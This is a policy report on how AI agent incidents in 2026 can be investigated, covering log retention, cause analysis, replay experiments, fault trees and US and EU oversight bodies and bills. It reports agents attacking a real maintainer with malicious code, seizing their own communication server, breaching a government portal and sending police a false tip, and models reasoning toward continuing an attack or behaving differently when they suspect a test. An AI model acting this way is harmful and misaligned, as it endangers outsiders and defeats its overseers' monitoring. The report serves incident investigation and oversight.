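Thirty days is short compared with the time it took to discover the 2026 incidents. At least three of Anthropic's went unnoticed for ten weeks or more, but they happened in the company's own tests and it still had the transcripts. If a customer's agent had done the same things without triggering an alert, the default period would have run out before anyone noticed. Alerts are also an unreliable guide to which records are worth keeping. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors,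 reported 38 percent of the incidents.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies store complete logs for a default period, extend it when someone needs to investigate, and keep logs longer for agents doing riskier work, such as making purchases or handling weapons-related material. Investigators would see the full logs, while public reports could leave out personal information. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it depends on knowing in advance which uses are risky. Few people would have thought it risky for a small model to invent practice tasks on web pages, yet one doing so sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a killing.

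Long tasks create another gap because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. In the AISI incident, the summary called real people "personas". An investigator who had only the summaries would be working from evidence that already contained the model's mistake.

Repairs also destroy evidence. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, lists data updates, retraining and incident response among the points at which an AI system can go wrong. Each of these also changes the system the investigator wants to examine, so somebody needs to copy the system before anyone fixes it.

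Records of staff decisions are probably the easiest to lose. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving documents such as risk registers, descriptions of safeguards, and the rules on who approves a change or passes on a warning. These documents describe what was supposed to happen, so an investigator still has to ask people what they did.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues draw on methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds and identify the records an investigator needs for each.

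| Kind of cause | What it covers | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | System documentation, change logs, the standing instructions, logs from the surrounding software |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent used or needed | The user's prompts, web pages and other material the agent read, tool versions, permissions and error messages |
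| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |

System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident. "Cognitive" here means observable flaws in an agent's output and behavior, and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

Suppose a coding agent has to add subscription payments to a website. It might overlook existing payment code (a failure of observation), fail to recognize that subscribers must pay again each month (understanding), build its own card form although a safer one is available (decision), or leave out the code that handles errors (action). Any of these failures could break the payment page, but they need different fixes.

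Without a company's records, an outsider may be able to establish only some of the causes of an incident. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal a user's confidential data. The email was a contextual factor, and the software that failed to filter it was a system factor. But nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to find out.

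Even the developer may struggle to identify a system factor. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes had combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial by itself. An investigator could find those changes in a change log but could not tell from it which combination was responsible.

In the AISI incident, the contextual factors included open internet access and a summary that described real people as personas. The cognitive error was treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect a system factor, that training had favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They had no access to the training records and could not confirm this.

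### Running the incident again

Investigators can identify possible causes from the records and test some of them with a replay. In a replay, they restore the model and its environment, check that the behavior happens again, then change one condition and compare how often it happens. They need to run each condition several times because a model's output is partly random and its behavior may vary between runs.

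AISI could not let Mythos 5 attack the maintainer again, so it replaced the internet with a simulator, in which another AI model wrote realistic responses based on the original transcripts. (NIST had a similar problem after the Station nightclub fire, and burned a copy of the stage.) The replay began just before Mythos 5 sent the malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 its own summary of the work so far, after removing the misleading language about personas, and let it continue for up to 50 turns.

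They then added up to 16 facts to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine settings, from no added facts to all 16, for 225 runs per model. In a separate test, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

- With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.
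- With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run.
- When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three runs out of 25.

The last comparison comes closest to changing a single condition, and the drop from 25 runs to three is far too large to be chance. At this point in the task, an explicit prohibition mattered much more than evidence about who the maintainer was. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasize the three runs in which the prohibition failed, and anyone relying on such instructions should be concerned about them. For an investigator, the other 22 matter as much, because they suggest that a clear limit would probably have stopped the attack. But an operator would normally put such a limit in the original instructions, and the experiment did not test that.

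The result may also be specific to this incident. In Anthropic's replays of a different break-in, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route after it was told plainly that the system was live.

The replay began when Mythos 5 was about to send the code, so it can show why the model continued but not why it chose this plan. By then the model had already worked on the attack, which may have made it more likely to go on. The attack also continued with the word "personas" removed, so the word was not necessary at this stage, but it may have helped to start the attack. To find out, AISI would have to start the replay earlier and keep the original summaries. Fewer of those runs would end in an attack, so AISI would need many more of them.

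### How many runs are enough

If a behavior has probability p in each run, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is the number of runs that gives a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

| Rate of the behavior | Runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 14 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
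| 2 percent | 149 |
| 0.5 percent | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

AISI's 25 runs per setting were more than enough to detect an attack that continued every time. But a behavior with a 2 percent rate would not appear in any of 25 runs about 60 percent of the time.

Comparing two conditions takes more runs. A common approximation for the number needed under each condition is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

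where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose an investigator thinks a clearer instruction cut a behavior from 2 percent of runs to 0.5 percent. Testing this takes about 860 runs with each version of the instruction, and on average those would produce only 17 cases with the old version and four with the new one. A drop from 50 percent to 10 percent needs only about 20 runs per condition.

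If the behavior never appears in n runs, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below roughly 3/n, which is about 1 percent for 300 runs. AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of its runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in one of 300 (0.3 percent), and Claude Opus 5.5 in none of 300. A difference of one run is no reason to think Opus 5.5 is safer than Mythos 5.1.

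A limit of 1 percent would still allow up to 10,000 incidents in a million runs. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the investigator would need about 30,000 clean runs. The limit also applies only to the kinds of task tested. AISI's 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were three attempts at each of 100 cybersecurity exercises, so they provide little evidence about an agent that fills in forms.

An investigator who tries enough conditions will eventually find a false cause. If 20 changes have no effect and each test carries a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, on average one change will appear to matter. Investigators usually guard against this by choosing the main comparisons before starting, or by repeating a surprising result with new runs.

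### Where replays fail

Replaying an incident requires the original model, which OpenAI's outside reviewers could not run. A newer version is a poor substitute. Mythos 5 attempted attacks in most of the simulated exercises, but an investigator who had only Mythos 5.1 would have seen one attack in 300 runs and might have concluded that the AISI incident was a fluke.

The outside world may also have changed since the incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, points out that an agent may have followed hidden instructions on someone else's web page that has since changed or vanished. If so, and the logs contain only the page's address, nobody can restore what the agent read. The investigator can still run the recorded prompts on the model without the software the customer built around it. If the failure recurs, it can happen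 without that software. Otherwise, the cause may lie in the software or in something missing from the logs.

Practical limits can also distort the results. In AISI's simulated exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote so much that 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before they were due to finish. It attempted to deliver malicious code in 8 percent of runs, and the figure might have been higher had those runs continued.

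A model's written reasoning can mislead an investigator, as it did in Anthropic's first account. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human developers who use Claude often have such a file. Another was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. All 15 supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue, a pattern the researchers call "motivated reasoning". The pattern is good evidence of a bias, but nobody can confirm the motive from the text alone.

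Interviewing the model has the same weakness. Most of the models in the replay attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An investigator should therefore ask in several ways and give more weight to what the model does than to what it says.

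In principle, researchers could examine the model's internal calculations, an approach called interpretability, instead of relying on the model's own account. Trout and colleagues do not expect this to be practical for incident investigations soon. Researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are, and they require extensive access to the model, which developers may refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

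Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In 89 percent of AISI's simulated exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they more often suspected that someone was testing whether they act as intended. They may have improved, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

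Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, so the results for that model are fairly safe from this objection. Replays of later models may be less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If replays become harder to trust, the original logs will matter more, because the model produced them before the investigation began.

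### When the model is only part of the cause

AISI found a serious fault in Mythos 5, but the model could reach the maintainer only because AISI had connected it to the open internet to give it a real attacker's tools. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. AISI (2026) treats the model's behavior as one aspect of the incident and says a test environment must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves.

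Fault-tree analysis is a way to keep both kinds of cause in view. Engineers have used it since the 1960s, first for missiles and later for nuclear plants. The investigator writes the failure at the top and works downward, asking at each step what had to happen for the step above to occur. An "and" joins conditions that all had to be present. An "or" joins alternatives, any of which would have been enough. A simple tree for the AISI incident might look like this:

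- **An agent attacks a real software maintainer.** This required all three of the following:
  - **The model tries to attack an outsider.** Possible reasons are a tendency from training, the lack of an explicit prohibition, or a summary that called real people personas.
  - **The agent can reach the outsider.** AISI had given it open internet access.
  - **Nobody stops it in time.** AISI had turned off some safety filters and had yet to introduce its new real-time monitoring.

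Because "and" joins the three main branches, removing any one of them would have prevented the attack. The model's behavior and AISI's decision about internet access were therefore both causes of the incident. The logic within the first branch is less certain. The replay showed that the attack could continue without the word "personas", but it did not show whether a tendency from training would have been enough to start it.

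Engineers also use fault trees to estimate risk. If a model attempts an attack in 2 percent of runs and a barrier fails to stop one attempt in ten, attacks succeed in 0.2 percent of runs. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two failures are independent, and with AI agents they may not be. A model persistent enough to attempt the attack may also be good at getting around the barrier. OpenAI's agents took control of the server they were using to communicate, and a calculation that treated the server's security as an independent safeguard would have underestimated the risk.

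Investigators can include a staff decision in a fault tree, but they cannot explain it by replaying the incident. Running OpenAI's models again would not reveal why its on-call staff advised on June 27 that a suspicious test did not need to stop. To find that out, an investigator needs messages, meeting notes and interviews. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the company used the system for something it was not designed to do, whether it ignored warnings from earlier tests, and whether staff had come to rely too much on the technology.

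Official investigators have established the causes of at least one AI incident, the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a 2022 study of the crash by Macrae, who identified 24 sources of risk, including organizational and cultural ones as well as faults in the technology. Macrae could do this because regulatory bodies had investigated the crash and published their reports. Few other AI incidents have been investigated this way. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 cases then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news stories, and found no official reports of this kind for most of them.

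## Who can investigate an AI incident today

Official investigators could examine the self-driving crash because it happened on a public road, where the NTSB already had authority. No American accident investigator has comparable authority over an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers. A NIST team could use the 2002 Act to demand a data center's plans if the building burned down and killed people, but NIST could not demand the logs of an agent that broke into a hospital's network while running in the same building.

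Other bodies can sometimes get evidence from an AI developer, though usually for some purpose other than explaining a failure.

| Body | How it can get evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, NIST's AI center | Voluntary agreements with developers | Developers can refuse |
| Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force | Voluntary reports and political pressure | No federal law clearly requires developers to report |
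| Justice Department | Grand jury subpoenas and search warrants | It needs a suspected crime |
| Federal Trade Commission | Compulsory demands for documents and testimony | It polices unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices |
| Congressional committees | Subpoenas | The majority party controls them |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Demands for documents and for access to models | It checks compliance with the AI Act |

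The Justice Department has the strongest powers of these, but criminal law fits AI incidents badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or exceeded the access they had. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that when an agent acts by itself, nobody is clearly responsible in this sense. Prosecutors could still investigate whether an employee intended the break-in, but they would have little reason to continue once they had ruled that out.

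On December 3 the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors who review compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors generally consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. The guidance may therefore encourage companies to keep better records, but it doesn't assign anyone to find out why a model misbehaved.

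Representative Casar could only write letters to Anthropic because his party was in the minority. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that agencies are not enforcing existing laws. *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White) reports that members at a December 2 hearing suggested existing legislation might be enough. A committee with subpoena power could question OpenAI's staff under oath about their June 27 decision to let a suspicious test continue, but it would need outside help to replay the incident.

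### CAISSI's mandate and money

CAISSI probably has the most suitable staff of any federal body. It tests advanced models, manages voluntary agreements with their developers, evaluates foreign models and is meant to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which uses the center's earlier name, describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend).

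No statute sets out these responsibilities, and no developer or federal agency has to act on what the center finds. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, which gave the center access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since made agreements. Having already tested a company's models would help the center replay an incident, but only if the company agreed and had kept the version involved.

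The center's position in the government was weak during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. That month the government also restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center seems to have tested one of them days beforehand, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

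A June 2026 executive order has since given the center a role in testing models before release, alongside the NSA. This testing is also voluntary.

The center had about $15 million for 2026. Up to $10 million came from Congress, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. One investigation costing as much as Surfside did in fiscal 2025 would take more than a third of the center's money. An AI investigation could need a great deal of computing instead of full-size concrete slabs. Even METR and Redwood Research's short review at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing.

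Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money as the American center and more than three times as many staff. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and credited the American center with none. The American center may have reported its findings privately, so this is weak evidence about the two teams' abilities and better evidence that the public can learn little about the center's work.

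### From the May workshop to the October guidance

NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on May 14, 2026, to start on the incident-response work that the AI Action Plan had given it. Raunak and Cihon told participants that NIST planned to start with two projects, one to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI systems and another to write recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that threaten national security or public safety.

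Another presentation at the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished information sharing from incident reporting, which people often conflate. In information sharing, developers, researchers, governments and civil society continually exchange information to learn from each other. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority of a particular event. Even an authority that is very good at receiving these reports may have no way to check whether they are accurate.

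NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, in the autumn. It covers current practice, gaps in preparation and response, and who should do what when an incident involves several organizations. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's notice of the report, the future work includes:

- updating SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to cybersecurity incident response;
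- possible new resources to help model developers prepare;
- monitoring and the collection of evidence;
- sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

When a customer's AI agent goes wrong, the developer has the model, the customer has the permissions and settings, and a third company may have the network records. Investigators need all of this evidence, but at present each company can reasonably assume that another is keeping it.

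NIST had already issued more specific guidance with the NSA and CISA in October, before it announced the report on November 2. The guidance contains ten practices, meant mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), a trade summary, notes that the guidance emphasizes unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The worst incidents of the summer occurred under those conditions.

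Much of the advice would help a later investigation. NIST, NSA and CISA want organizations to prepare for incidents by deciding how they will score severity, rehearsing their response, and working with independent auditors and evaluators. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems. A company like Hugging Face could use such a channel if it knew whose agents had attacked it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a think tank policy brief, recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.

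After an incident, the organization should preserve the evidence and reconstruct what its agents did. Hoefer lists several other steps in the guidance:

- keeping logs that resist tampering;
- analyzing the root cause;
- writing an after-action report, which records what happened and what should change;
- strengthening controls before the agents resume work.

Tamper-resistant logs would have been useful at OpenAI, where agents took control of the system that held their messages. Root-cause analysis might have led OpenAI to examine the June 27 alert more closely before it resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

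Under the last three practices, the organization should coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance provides channels for reporting control incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA, so the agencies could collect cases that a developer would not have to report under a law that covers only incidents that cause harm.

A developer can ignore all ten practices without breaking a federal law. Even if it follows them and preserves the evidence, the agencies cannot demand that evidence. The developer also carries out the root-cause analysis, so the agencies may receive a conclusion that they cannot test. If Anthropic had sent them its July explanation of the break-ins, they could have asked for the transcripts, but Anthropic could have declined. In NSA (2026), the agencies "strongly encourage" every organization using AI to adopt the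 practices. The guidance was written mainly for a much smaller group, and many organizations that use AI do not control the logs they would need.

### The White House reporting system

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is building its own reporting system. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the other unintended actions in October, the task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

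The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, to design a way for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk, part of which will cover "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

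Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report these incidents, so the task force's "must" had little legal backing. The administration could still put pressure on companies. It had already shown that it could block one company's models and delay another's, and a developer hoping to release its next model has good reason to cooperate. But this pressure depends on which officials are paying attention, and it works better for getting a company to admit that something happened than for getting the records that would explain it.

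At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), carrying a Reuters report. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) adds that the task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

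Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* gives the most detailed account. It reports that agencies were advised to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months and that Michael was still developing the reporting protocol with the companies. Emergent sells software and is not a news organization, so the details deserve some caution, but the other reports are broadly consistent with its account.

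Leniency might bring in more reports, since a company that fears a fine has a reason to keep quiet. But the task force can only advise federal agencies. Its advice does not stop a victim from suing or a state attorney general from bringing a case, and a regulator's leniency can end after a year. Congress could offer firmer protection, but the main federal law on sharing cybersecurity information, which shields companies that share threat data, was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

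CISA is not on the task force, although it helped write the October guidance and normally works with the companies that run power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the task force could have trouble working with those companies as a result. Developers also face some duplication, because the October guidance invites them to notify NIST, the NSA and CISA, while Michael is designing another reporting channel at the Pentagon. Unless somebody combines the two channels, each may receive only part of the record.

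### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried using a board modeled on the NTSB to investigate computer failures. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security. Its members came from federal agencies and industry, including cybersecurity companies and Google. President Biden ordered its creation, but Congress never wrote it into law or gave it subpoena power, so the board relied on companies agreeing to talk.

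Its best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned an intrusion into Microsoft's email service the year before. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes the service used to verify users. They used the forged passes to read the mail of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

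The board also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company had published a post giving a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Neither Microsoft nor the board established how the hackers got the key.

This was an impressive result for a body that could not compel anyone to answer. Microsoft cooperated, and refusing would have been awkward for a major government supplier after hackers had read a cabinet member's email. A developer with few government contracts might find it easier to refuse. Subpoenas would not necessarily have produced the missing explanation either, since a company cannot hand over logs it never kept.

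Industry members brought expertise that the government would have struggled to hire, but also conflicts of interest. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, stepped aside from the Microsoft inquiry. This problem would be worse in AI investigations, because a handful of companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, and those companies compete directly with one another.

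In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members with a memo that ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never published a report on the campaign. Nobody had revived the board by July 2026. If a statute had created the board, a department head could not have ended it with a memo, though it might still have lacked money or good appointments.

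### The bills in Congress

Several bills would change who has to tell the government about an AI incident. They would do much less to help anyone investigate one.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the **AI Incident Reporting Act** on June 25, 2026. It would require developers to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain incidents, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), the bill covers models that try to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine an operator's control. It also covers unauthorized access to model weights and incidents involving chemical, biological, nuclear or cybersecurity threats. Moran kept it separate from broader AI legislation,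 hoping it would pass more easily.

The deadline would help in some cases. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would probably have known within a week, but Australia might still have had to wait. The bill also wouldn't shorten the time it takes to discover an incident, which was the larger problem with the invented tip to Philadelphia's police.

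**The FRONTIER Act.** This bill has a shorter deadline of 72 hours and goes further in other ways. The largest developers would need annual independent audits, and about five of them would have to retain a licensed outside organization to assess their models continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use, including internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

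The bill gives officials no power to investigate, so they could not subpoena records or demand documents. An incident report would have to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and say whether it involved internal use, though later regulations could require more. The Secretary could therefore order a model turned off without being able to demand the logs that would show what it had done. This could quickly become a problem, because a developer could challenge the order at an expedited hearing where the government would have to prove its case.

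The outside auditors might fill part of the gap, since they would already know the company's systems. But the developer would choose and pay them, which is uncomfortably similar to BRE's relationship with the manufacturers whose cladding it tested. Apparently because of this risk, the bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the audit industry remained independent. Employees could send information through the bill's confidential reporting channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for doing so.

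**The AI Security and Innovation Act** would put NIST's AI center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on the day Moran introduced his. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but preferred to settle the figure later. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

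A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center, and might make it easier to hire people. It would not require developers to give the center anything, though the bill calls for a study of whether the center needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. The committee approved a separate bill for a voluntary NIST program to track flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which could help investigators notice that the same fault had appeared elsewhere.

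**The review board bill.** In November, members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the proposal to a series of technology outages, and reports that lawmakers also want safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. Of the four bills, this one comes closest to creating an investigator. A board created by Congress would have the legal basis that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. To do more than that board did, it would also need staff who could rerun a model and the power to demand evidence.

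These bills are all far from becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, must start again.

### Reporting duties in the states and Europe

State laws require developers to report some incidents to officials, but they do not create a team to find the cause. Under California's SB 53, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to report has applied to few of the events of 2026. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline but essentially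 the same definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met that definition. The FRONTIER Act would override all three states' reporting rules.

European Union law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it gives the Office power to investigate. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, since it killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

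Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model through a software interface or by examining the source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that refuse, with a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American agency has equivalent powers over AI developers, and METR had no similar powers at OpenAI.

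The Commission uses these powers as a regulator, so its investigation could establish whether OpenAI complied but not what caused the break-in. GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with one another. It recommends requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near-misses, and specifying which data developers must preserve.

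OpenAI may also be able to argue that the AI Act's duties don't cover the main model behind the break-in, because they apply to models that a company places on the European market and OpenAI never planned to release this one. The Commission has a firmer claim to examine GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that was also involved.

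## Turning findings into AI standards

Even if an investigator got a developer's records and worked out why an agent had broken into another company's computers, other developers would still have to change what they do. After a building collapse, NIST can propose a change to a model building code that many cities already enforce, but AI has no such code. A finding about AI could go into several documents. Some take a few months to write and have no legal force, while the first with a clear legal effect in Europe took more than three years.

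### From a quick guideline to a European standard

| Document | Who decides what goes in | How long a recent example took | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline or advisory | NIST, sometimes with other agencies | October 2026 key practices: about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in | Voluntary |
| Revised NIST guide | NIST, after public comment | SP 800-61: one year from draft to final version | Voluntary for companies |
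| Profile of a NIST framework | NIST, after comments and workshops | Cyber AI Profile: first draft December 2025, still under discussion in spring 2026 | Voluntary |
| International standard | National standards bodies | ISO/IEC 24970: more than two years to reach a final draft | Voluntary until a law or contract requires it |
| European harmonised standard | European standards bodies, then the European Commission | EN 18286: three years and five months from request to legal effect | The EU presumes that those who follow it comply with the law |

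NIST does not need anyone's vote to publish a guideline, which is why the October practices could follow the summer's incidents so closely.

Revising an existing guide is also fairly quick once someone starts. NIST published a draft of its current guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, in April 2024 and the final version a year later. But that guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced an edition from August 2012, so a finding from 2014 could have taken a decade to be included.

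NIST's profiles adapt its general frameworks to particular subjects, and the Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its first draft drew more than 1,400 comments. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the agency was still asking in April whether the profile should rank its recommendations by priority. The feedback included a suggestion to agree on minimum standards for telemetry, the records a system automatically produces about its activity. A finding about missing logs would be relevant to those standards.

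Consensus standards take longer because a committee has to agree. The main international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the standards organizations ISO and IEC run jointly. It is writing a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* dates the project's registration to March 15, 2024. National bodies could vote on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), from November 2025 to February 2026. The standard reached the final-draft stage that spring but was still unfinished in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

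The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, builds on this work. Under a 1991 agreement, ISO and its European counterpart CEN avoid writing the same standard twice. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content on logging, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, will connect that content to the AI Act. NIST takes part in the international committees, so a finding by American investigators could pass through SC 42 into a European standard. The finding might then have more legal force in Europe than in the United States.

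The European route has been slow. The Commission asked for the first AI Act standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025, with the standards still unfinished, the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, decided that some of them could skip the final formal vote if an earlier consultation went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary" and promises to deal with comments from the consultation in the next version. This saves time, but a commenter who has found a real flaw must wait for that version to see it fixed. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

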